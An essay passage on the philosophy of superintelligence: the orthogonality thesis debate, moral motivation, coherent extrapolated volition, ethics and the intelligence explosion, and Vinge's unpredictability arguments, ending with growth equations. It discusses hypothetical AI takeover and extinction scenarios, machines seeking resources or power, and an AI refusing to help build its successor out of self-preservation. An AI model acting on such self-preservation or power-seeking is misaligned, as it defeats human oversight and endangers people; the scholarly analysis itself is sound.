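Philosophers often set Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012 against the Kantian view. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could argue about ethics better than anyone and still have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Because the thesis concerns goals and not judgments, it leaves open whether better reasoning improves ethical judgment, but it casts doubt on whether better judgment would change what a machine does.

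Bostrom argues that members of an intelligent social species may be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation, but that an artificial mind need not have any of these motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that this establishes only that hostile AI is possible, though people use the orthogonality thesis as if it made hostile AI likely. The criticism is fair, because how often engineers would produce a clever machine with terrible goals depends on how they build and train it.

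Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more basic objection. They reconstruct the usual case for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to outperform people in practically every field, including ethics. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

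Müller and Cannon imagine a descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Those who warn of existential risk suppose that such a machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine that can look beyond the board for ways to win couldn't also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

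Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine can consider an idea without accepting it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If a machine values only Go victories, "killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal" is also false by its own standard, so rejecting that claim doesn't necessarily show a lack of intelligence.

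Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change the machine's goal. A machine that exists to make paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it would refuse, much as Gandhi would refuse the pill. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger machine that promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses. The first machine would then give up its goal for the sake of paperclips, and its ethics would be no better than before.

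This answers the charge that the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to an army's general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general is still trying to win the war, and considering more means doesn't require anyone to question that goal.

The reply is weaker as a prediction about real machines. It assumes a machine with one clear and stable final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes part of his reasoning circular. He also suggests that people revise their goals because they are unsure what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. A machine that absorbed many half-formed aims from human writing might be in the same position. It could change its aims on reflection, as people do, but the change might not be an improvement, since reflection can lead people to join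 cults as well as leave them.

### Whether moral judgments motivate

Internalists about moral motivation hold that sincerely judging an act to be right gives a person at least some motive to do it. Externalists hold that the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as a desire to be good. Suppose a rich woman says she ought to give to famine relief, yet never feels any inclination to give. Internalists would doubt that she means it. Externalists would point to a man with severe depression who still knows he ought to visit his mother but no longer feels any motivation to go.

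Internalism gives only limited support to the claim that ethics would rise with intelligence. If, as internalists hold, a judgment that does not motivate a machine is not a genuine moral judgment, then a machine that merely predicts what people would call wrong has not made one. Its good predictions would not be evidence of good ethical evaluation. Stronger motives can also override the motivation that comes with a genuine moral judgment. A doctor who believes she should report a colleague's mistake may want to do so but keep quiet to protect her job.

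Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt that this rescues the case for existential risk, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other motives, and the Go program needs only the goal of winning. Müller and Cannon also report that Bostrom draws support from Hume's theory of motivation without relying on it, since the orthogonality thesis can be true even if beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves.

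According to Häggström, intelligence would force a machine to behave morally only if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He cites a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, in which 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On motivation, 35% favoured internalism, 30% favoured externalism, and the rest favoured neither. If each of Häggström's three conditions had an independent 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 22%.

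People might not survive even if a superintelligence were perfectly moral. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. In that world, a perfectly moral superintelligence would rearrange all available matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient form, so the machine would kill everyone. Chalmers's inference that a supermoral machine would be benign therefore depends on what morality requires.

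Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a machine's changing goals as a path that may settle somewhere. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. Between these extremes, it might have a few places to settle, as rain falling on a mountain range ends up in one of several rivers. Designers could then choose where the path begins, but they wouldn't be free to choose any goal they liked.

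Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people with power in the future would agree on an accurate view of what is good and also want to promote it. It argues that partial agreement combined with trade is a more likely route to a nearly ideal future. If some people want wilderness and others want cities, they can divide the land without either group persuading the other. Such trade could bring good results without any growth in ethics. But it would do little for cattle, which have nothing to trade, unless some of the people trading already cared about them.

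### Coherent extrapolated volition

At sixteen, Yudkowsky believed that a powerful enough self-improving machine would turn out friendly without further help. He later called this a huge philosophical blunder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that designers instead give the machine the goal of working out what humankind would want under better conditions, then acting on the wishes that people would share.

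By "volition" Yudkowsky means what somebody wants in a deeper sense than what they choose. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would have chosen B had he known. The machine would extrapolate from people as they are to what they would want if they

- knew more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes;
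- thought faster, like somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes but would find a simpler way after another week's thought;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had "grown up farther together", so that the machine predicts how they would influence one another.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with a murder. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

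The machine would start from everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, rather than from its programmers or a panel of the wise. He tests this choice by imagining that terrorists were writing the program and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present values and to include the whole world. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it.

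He uses three measures to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, such as when somebody has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, such as when somebody would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine should consult a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

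Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, which people would correct if they knew more, and others from poor solutions, which they would abandon if they thought longer. He also argues that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well.

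But hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual and roughly balanced. If nine-tenths of humanity despised the remaining tenth, their contempt would add up just as goodwill does. Yudkowsky acknowledges this danger and considers the possibility that only 20% of people care about kindness, and that the other 80% would vote to exclude them or to let anybody with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds. He would let a "Last Judge" look at the result and decide whether to switch the machine off, but not steer it. He also accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail harmlessly.

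The proposal's outcome therefore depends largely on whether cruel people would become kinder if they knew more and thought longer. Singer's escalator argument gives some reason to think they would, though Hume gives some reason to doubt it. Letting people become more like the selves they wish to be wouldn't guarantee kindness, because some people wish they were more ruthless. The proposal does offer a way to improve ethical judgment without assuming that moral facts exist. It also makes acting on that judgment the machine's goal from the start, so it doesn't rely on intelligence to supply the motive. But it doesn't imply that a machine that better understands what people want would build better AI.

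### Whether ethics speeds up the loop or slows it down

Ethics could speed up research by making cooperation easier. Two laboratories that trust each other can share results instead of running the same experiment twice, and they spend less on lawyers and security. Selfish laboratories can get some of this benefit from contracts and inspections, so moral growth is only one source of trust. Better ethics might also lead researchers to choose more valuable aims, but those aims may have nothing to do with building better AI. For example, a programmer who comes to believe that fighting malaria matters more than making chatbots faster may leave AI research.

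Ethics could also slow the loop. Chalmers describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which people give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People could then study each generation before allowing the next. Goldhaber, in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, hopes that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people of the danger of an explosion, and that humanity could coordinate around their advice. He also quotes David Mannheim, who points out that an AI system working on its successor is helping to replace itself. A system that refused for that reason would be acting from self-preservation rather than ethics, but it would still slow the loop.

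How much either influence matters depends on how close the loop is to stalling. If each improvement leads on average to 1.05 further improvements, progress accelerates. If scrupulous machines then turned down one improvement in ten, the average would fall to 0.945 and progress would eventually stop. If the average started at 0.95 and cooperation raised it by a tenth, it would reach 1.045 and progress would accelerate. If the average were 3, neither change would make much difference to whether an explosion happened.

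Competition makes ethics less effective at slowing AI development, because scruples restrain only the developers who have them. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber concedes that building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter ones. He also warns that AI companies would have reason to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks. If one careful laboratory pauses while three careless ones continue, the pause may affect which laboratory leads more than it slows AI development.

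### The wisdom explosion

The proposal for a wisdom explosion comes closest to an explicit account of ethical improvement leading to further ethical improvement. Leong published it in October 2024 as part of an entry that won third prize in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. He describes it as much the same as an intelligence explosion but with wisdom in place of intelligence, and admits that this is vague. His idea of wisdom goes well beyond ethics to include good strategy, good coordination and persuading people without manipulating them.

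Wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which of their assumptions they should question, and both skills help them become wiser still. Leong prefers to pursue this through a system of people and AI working together, perhaps across several organisations that pool their resources. He doesn't expect it to happen inside a single machine. Those involved would need some wisdom to begin with, but he thinks the main requirement is not to be so ideological that they can't escape their existing views.

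Leong thinks this would be safer than an intelligence explosion. The wisest people aren't always the cleverest, so fairly weak AI models might be enough. Reckless people would be less interested in building wise machines and worse at it, and if they succeeded, the machines' advice might make them less reckless. In a race for raw capability, by contrast, reckless people gain resources, while responsible people need time to work out what to do.

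But judging advice well already takes wisdom. A cult member may get better at finding advisers who agree with the cult, and believe at each step that he has grown wiser. A programmer who followed bad advice would soon find out, because her program would crash. Leong recognises that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, since developers can use problems with known answers or a simulator. He replies that developers could use such methods for wisdom too if they were more careful. That may work for strategy, where a plan can fail visibly, but it's harder to see what would reveal a mistaken judgment about what people owe to animals.

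Leong's loop also leads from wisdom to more wisdom, and it doesn't show that wisdom would help anyone build AI faster. Leong expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe, so he considers it an advantage that work on wisdom would probably do less to advance AI capabilities.

### When knowledge outruns morality

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that gains in knowledge can make the world more dangerous unless morality keeps up. They make this case in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start from the fact that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in a few seconds, but few people ever get the chance to save a dozen lives so quickly. Science increases both the harm that one person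 can do and the number of people who can do it.

Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If only a hundred people have the means, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about one in 10,000. If ten million people have the means, it is almost certain. If the number of people with the means grows a thousandfold, the share willing to use them would have to fall a thousandfold to keep the risk from rising. Moral progress could therefore be real but much too slow to offset the spread of destructive technology.

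Persson and Savulescu expect moral improvement to be slow because people evolved in small groups, where they could affect only those around them. Most people still care far more about their families than about strangers, and feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Education can teach them that distant suffering matters without making them feel that it does. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement, including drugs or genetic changes that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

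John Harris, another philosopher, replied that reasoning is one of the main ways people become more moral. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that evidence can correct. He is right about false beliefs, but they don't account for every moral failure. Many people already believe they should give more to the poor, and another argument for giving may not lead them to give more. Researchers can measure whether people who study ethics behave better.

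The evolutionary part of the argument doesn't carry over directly to machines. An AI system has no family or ancestral community to favour, so it might find impartiality easier than people do. But much of people's concern for others begins with sympathy for those close to them, and a machine would not inherit that sympathy.

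## Arguments on what people could foresee or understand beyond superintelligence

Vernor Vinge believed that the arrival of minds greater than human ones would make forecasting impossible, because "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait by whether the animals that have it survive. A hedgehog, for example, rolls into a ball because this protected its ancestors for millions of years, and it has no way to anticipate cars. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such tests even faster would be as far ahead of people as people are of the lower animals.

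Vinge didn't think speed alone would have this effect. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He expected "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought, to shape the world after the singularity, and admitted he had only analogies for what it would be like. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect early. They could once place unknowable developments millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into an "opaque wall" much sooner.

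These arguments depend on the principle that a lesser mind can't work out what a greater one will do. The dog is a less convincing example of this than it seems. A dog doesn't know what a vaccination is, but it may learn that a certain turn in the road leads to the vet, so it can predict something about its owner without understanding her reasons.

### The black-hole comparison

Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't mention black holes. He explained in 1998 that he had taken "singularity" partly from general relativity and meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. This is a weaker claim than an absolute limit on foresight, since people sometimes find the more complicated model.

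A black hole has both a singularity and an event horizon, and popular accounts often confuse them. At the singularity, in the centre, the equations give an infinite density and stop making sense. The event horizon is a boundary further out, and no light from inside it can escape. Physics still works there. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, and a traveller who fell across its horizon might notice nothing, because the difference in pull between her head and her feet would be about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. Outsiders would lose sight of her, but they could calculate that she would reach the singularity within about a minute.

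People who speak of an event horizon in history could mean any of three things.

- *No view*: outsiders can't observe what is going on. A sealed letter is like this, although someone who recognises her bank's envelope may guess what is inside.
- *No prediction*: outsiders can't tell what will happen. Spectators at a roulette table see everything and still can't call the number.
- *No return*: whoever passes a certain point can't go back. A parachutist who has just jumped has an excellent view and a fair idea of where she will land.

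Nobody can see inside a black hole from outside, and nobody who enters one can return. The event horizon claim is mainly about prediction and understanding, and the comparison fails in that respect because physicists can predict the fate of a traveller they can no longer see.

Hutter uses the event horizon comparison to describe a point of no return. He suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable, since politics and markets make it very hard to stop work on AI or on faster computers. Similarly, a spaceship close to a black hole might be able to escape in principle but still be doomed because its engines are too weak. If he is right, people could pass the point of no return even if they foresaw quite clearly what would follow.

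Unlike a black hole's horizon, a limit on prediction also depends on who is predicting. In the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however fast everything else was changing. Michael Lorrey, quoted in den Otter's *Re: Singularity* (1998), thought that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people's own intelligence would grow on the way and let them see further, as a sailor's horizon retreats before the ship. His argument does not apply to people whose intelligence does not grow in this way.

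### Hutter's view from outside and inside

Hutter imagines a society of software minds and asks what ordinary humans would see of it. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers.

In an inward explosion, outsiders gradually lose touch. They help to build the machines at first, and later can only watch. When the insiders' affairs become too fast to follow, outsiders record them and play the recordings in slow motion. If the insiders live a thousand times faster than people do, one day's recording takes 2.7 years to watch, so the backlog keeps growing. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up either, and outsiders are left with coarse statistics, such as how much heat the machines give off. The insiders could slow down to explain things, but a human brain can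 take in only so much. Somebody who enlarged her brain with hardware could take in more, but the hardware would gradually do most of the thinking and she would become an insider. Hutter doubts that the remaining outsiders would eventually connect what they were measuring with intelligence, since to them it would look like an interesting physical phenomenon.

In an outward explosion, the more pressing problem for outsiders is that they compete with the insiders for matter and energy and lose. They can flee only until the expansion overtakes them. People could notice this happening without understanding the insiders.

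If the minds inside the computers and their surroundings speed up together, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. In the extreme case it seems to stop, because their infinite future fits into a finite stretch of outside time. Hutter observes that this reverses what happens at a black hole, where people at a safe distance see a falling astronaut slow down and never cross the horizon. If the extra computing power goes into making more minds instead of faster ones, no individual gets cleverer, though the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside.

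However, a lag does not by itself prevent understanding. Someone who watches a fast game of noughts and crosses in slow motion can understand every move, and no player, however fast, can improve on perfect play. Hutter accepts that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, outsiders could replay the insiders' lives and understand them for as long as their equipment lasted. He thinks people are unlikely to be that close to the limit.

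He supports his view with an argument from information theory. The insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory. Compression removes patterns. For example, a page containing "ab" five hundred times shrinks to the instruction "write ab five hundred times". A file with no patterns left to remove is indistinguishable from random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise too.

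But a compressed file looks random only to someone who lacks the decoder. A compressed nursery rhyme also looks like noise, though people can easily understand the rhyme itself. The argument shows that outsiders might be unable to read the insiders' files, which is a problem of access rather than comprehension. Perfect compression is also unrealistic, because no program can find the shortest description of every file, and engineers often put some repetition back so that a single wrong digit doesn't ruin the message.

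Compression also can't hide physical traces. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat. An outsider who measures a megawatt of heat therefore knows that the machines are erasing at most about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits a second, but not what they are thinking. In wartime, intelligence officers who couldn't read the enemy's messages have inferred troop movements by counting the messages and locating the transmitters. Hutter's coarse statistics might support similar inferences, but whether they could reveal or date an explosion in time to be useful is a separate statistical problem.

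### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The main reply to Vinge is that people can often predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. Suppose that a club player faces a champion whose Elo rating is 800 points higher. Under the rating formula, the club player should score about one point in every hundred games, so he can be nearly certain of losing. Yet even if he had a 60% chance of guessing each of the champion's moves, which is very generous, his chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game would be about one in 750 million. If he could reliably predict every move, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as the champion.

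Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, made a proof out of this last point in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). It runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. Then she could make the same decisions herself.
3. So she would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, which is a contradiction.

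Yampolskiy concludes that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goals. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It doesn't rule out predicting some actions, as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will recapture when their queen is taken, or predicting results.

The third step is also open to doubt. Someone with an exact copy of a superintelligent machine could find out what the machine will decide by giving the copy the same inputs, and owning the copy would not make that person superintelligent. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy is making the prediction. That seems right, but it means that what outsiders can foresee depends partly on their tools.

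The chess example is also limited because the club player's prediction depends on knowing that the champion wants to win, and what counts as winning. If the champion were playing his six-year-old daughter, he might lose on purpose. Outsiders may have only a vague idea of a superintelligence's goals. Even if they know them, they may not be able to foresee the side effects. A passenger who offers a taxi driver a fortune to reach the airport by six can expect to arrive on time, but can't tell how many red lights the driver will run, which matters more to people crossing the road than whether the passenger catches the flight.

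### Bostrom's routes to prediction

Bostrom listed three ways to learn something about a superintelligence's goals without being as intelligent as it is.

If programmers succeed in giving a machine a goal, and it keeps that goal, anyone who knows what they intended knows roughly what the machine will try to do. Greater intelligence would make the machine more likely to succeed. Predicting from design matters more if the orthogonality thesis is true, because people could then infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. This approach fails if the programmers make a mistake, or if nobody knows which programmers will finish first.

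*Inheritance.* A machine made by copying a person's brain might keep that person's motives. If engineers copied a surgeon's brain, for example, the surgeon's former colleagues would have some idea of how the copy would treat patients. Their predictions would become less reliable the more the engineers or the copy itself changed what had been copied.

*Shared sub-goals.* Certain sub-goals are useful for many different final goals. A machine that plays chess and a machine that looks for malaria drugs both need electricity, and both will do better if they keep running, improve their own thinking and acquire more resources. A blog post from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, concludes that these shared sub-goals make superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint". "Slightly" seems about right, because an observer who expects a machine to look for more computing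 power doesn't know whether it will buy, build or steal the computers. Also, a machine whose only goal is to add up a column of figures and then stop has no use for extra resources.

The argument from shared sub-goals partly reverses Vinge's. A more intelligent machine is less likely to overlook a step that would help it reach its goal, so in this respect greater intelligence makes it more predictable.

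Hutter also argues from competition that, whatever goals the software minds start with, those that want computing power will tend to get more of it and spread, so most of the society will soon consist of such minds. One can predict this without understanding any of the minds, just as a doctor can predict that bacteria will become resistant to an overused antibiotic without knowing which mutation will cause it. But the argument depends on many minds competing, so it would not apply to a society that is really a single mind, a possibility Hutter also considers.

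### The Extropy symposium

Vinge's critics put their case to him directly in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for the online magazine *Extropy*, and 13 did. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that Vinge and the commentators then joined a two-week open discussion on the Extropians mailing list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues later republished eight of the contributions as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

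The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that forecasters don't need certainty, only grounds for thinking some futures more probable than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could say that he very likely would. Nielsen thought that people could at least exclude some futures, because a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics. It couldn't send signals faster than light, for example. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that had been available since the 1920s, so people may be able to learn more about the limits on superintelligence from physics they already have. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict how social and political institutions would develop.

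Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Even the most intelligent machine couldn't send a probe to the nearest star in less than about four years. What it would do there depends on its goals. Bostrom suggested that the future might run along one of a few "tracks", each leading to a world that contains as much as possible of whatever the builders of the first superintelligence valued. But he noted that it might be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, for example, and that people who did work it out might still have no idea what living in such a world would feel like.

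The philosopher Max More used economics to argue for a "surge" instead of a singularity. He expected that even a superintelligence would need money, materials and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Bostrom agreed that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents, but suspected that there might be only one. Economics is therefore a less dependable guide than physics, because a machine with no rivals may not need to trade with anybody but would still be bound by limits such as the speed of light.

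Vinge had compared people faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can describe and reason about almost anything. His example was quantum computers, which scientists had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious study. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued that if a human mind can carry out any set of instructions, a superior mind differs from it only as a fast computer with a large memory differs from a slow one with a small memory. On this view, a person with enough time could follow whatever the superior mind thought.

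But a person can follow a calculation without understanding it. A clerk could carry out a chess program's search by hand, taking about 32 years to check a billion positions at one a second, and might still not see why the chosen move was good. Sullivan's argument shows at most that people could in principle understand any superhuman thought. In practice they may have to rely on summaries. Hanson's argument is stronger for how a mind works in general than for a particular decision.

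Vinge answered that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to find a less mysterious picture plausible, in which a superhuman mind might be not much deeper than a person at the top level but have extraordinarily good intuition underneath. During the mailing-list discussion, Vinge (1998) reduced his position in *Singularity: Vinge responds* to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued and that its progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He said that he enjoyed speculating about the world after the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several scenarios by how likely he thought them.

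Hanson then gave up, writing in a reply in the thread *Singularity: Vinge responds* that he had been wrong to assume that Vinge had a specific enough concept to hold the discussion together. His frustration is understandable, because the claim that survived is hard to dispute and much weaker than the one he had set out to criticise. A future world can be harder to understand than the past without being completely hidden from us. Hanson himself pictured our view of the future as fading into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

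One post in the thread *Re: The Singularity* made the stronger claim more precise. Its writer noted that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. The writer thought Vinge was worried that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities. This would be a more serious failure than a wrong forecast. A forecaster can assign a 10% chance to "something nobody has thought of", but nobody can prepare for it in detail. As a counterexample, the writer cited Benjamin Franklin, who had thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead by freezing, some two centuries early.

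Other participants made posthumans incomprehensible by definition. In another post titled *Re: The Singularity*, one held that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be "no different from a wind-up toy". But a woman can know what her husband will order at a restaurant without thinking of him as a machine. And if "posthuman" simply means "unpredictable", the claim that posthumans will be unpredictable is no evidence about what anyone is likely to build.

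### Knowing nothing and expecting good or ill

It's hard to hold both that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity and that it will be good. Yudkowsky came close to doing so in his contribution to the symposium. He dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards and wrote that he couldn't model the singularity, but answered "Yes" when asked whether it would be a good thing. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better at working out what is ultimately good and more likely to act on it. That is a prediction about how they would behave, and he later abandoned the reasoning behind it.

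Vinge had a similar difficulty. He thought the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", yet he also wrote that it could be "pretty bad" and that human extinction was one possibility.

Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't tell whether any action would help. Vinge compared people to hikers who can start an avalanche but may not know which nudge is the right one. Choosing where to nudge requires some idea of where the snow will go.

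A pessimist might reply that ignorance of the details is itself a reason for gloom. People need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of arranging the matter on Earth would not provide them, so a drastic change that no one can predict in detail would probably be harmful. This is a reasonable argument if the machine's goals have nothing to do with human survival. If its makers had managed to give it some concern for people, its actions could help people even if they couldn't understand them. Both the pessimist and the optimist therefore need a view about the machine's goals.

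### Whether people could recognise a better ethics

If a superintelligence arrived at a better ethics, people might not be able to tell. Fly argues that human norms, values and laws are a form of compression. Because working memory holds so little, people reduce complicated situations to rules simple enough to use. For example, a driver who could see every child and calculate every stopping distance would not need a speed limit outside a school. A superintelligence might be able to judge each case in full, and its judgments might look wrong to people who knew only the rules. Groups can deal with more than individuals can, but in Fly's view this only moves the horizon further away.

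Fly's evidence is weaker than his argument requires. He cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which strain on working memory under time pressure reduced the share of utilitarian decisions, which aim for the greatest total benefit, from about 93% to 70%. This suggests that straining working memory changes moral judgments, but it doesn't show that the strain makes them worse unless the utilitarian answer was the right one. Fly also cites the long dispute over abortion, but concedes that the two sides may simply hold incompatible values, which more memory would not reconcile. And he admits that it's unclear how researchers could identify a moral consideration beyond human comprehension.

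The idea of compression also fits some norms better than others. A tenant can plan her life around a lease because the landlord has promised not to reconsider it every morning, and a landlord with unlimited memory would have the same reason to keep that promise. Fly acknowledges that norms may do more than save effort, and mentions the view that moral wisdom may require the experience of being vulnerable.

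Even if people couldn't reach a superintelligence's moral conclusions, they might be able to check them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not prime by multiplying its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding them had taken him three years of Sundays, but a careful schoolchild can check the multiplication in a few minutes. In 2016, when AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. They came to admire it as the game went on, although hardly any of them would have played it.

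Moral arguments can work in a similar way. In 1788 British abolitionists published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed how tightly traders packed their captives. Few people who saw it could have gathered the evidence themselves, and many had probably never questioned the trade, but they could still ask whether they would accept such treatment for their own families.

A moral conclusion is harder to check than a multiplication. People can check the facts behind it, look for gaps in the reasoning, and see whether the same principle gives the right answer in cases they are already sure about. But a false moral argument may convince everyone who hears it, whereas Cole's audience would have caught a wrong factor. The cases people are sure about are also an imperfect test, because many people were once sure that slavery was natural. People would have good reason to think a machine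 had gone wrong if it concluded that torturing innocent people for fun was permissible, but they would have to listen to its reasons if it concluded that keeping pets was wrong.

Long arguments are also hard to check. If a reader has a 99.9% chance of checking each step correctly, she will get through 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. Mathematicians can use a program to check every line of a long proof against agreed rules, but ethics has no agreed rules of that kind.

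Where people could no longer check a superintelligence's reasoning, they would have to decide whether to trust it. Fly cites religion as a precedent, since believers have long held themselves morally responsible while worshipping a god whose reasons they don't claim to understand. But trusting a superior mind is different from recognising that its ethics is better, and trust alone would not show believers that they had trusted the wrong god.

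Vinge thought the strangeness might extend to ethics, because ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that exchange a little information through speech. If minds could copy themselves and merge, it would be unclear who had to keep a promise that one of them made before the merger. People can already understand that question, even without a settled answer. Vinge still expected some notions of ethics to apply in the new era, and mentioned a rule he attributed to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. People might not understand why a superintelligence followed that rule, but as its inferiors they could judge for themselves how it was treating them.

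## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

People who couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasoning might still be able to measure how fast it was improving. To turn those measurements into a forecast, they would need a growth equation, which relates the speed of improvement to the level already reached. Growth equations show what an intelligence explosion would depend on, but they can't show that AI will set one off.

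### Growth below, at and above the exponential rate

Let A stand for the capability of AI and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

where k sets the general pace and the growth exponent p sets how much existing capability speeds up further progress. If p is 0, progress is equally fast at every level. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and if p is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast.

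When p is 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and the solution is the exponential A = A₀e<sup>kt</sup>, where A₀ is the starting level. For every other p, A<sup>1−p</sup> changes by a constant (1 − p)k each year. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.2 a year. If p is 0.5, the square root of A rises by 0.1 a year, so A grows roughly as the square of time. If p is 1.5, one divided by the square root of A falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero after ten years, when A becomes infinite. For any p above 1, A reaches infinity at time 1/[(p − 1)kA₀<sup>p−1</sup>].

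| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
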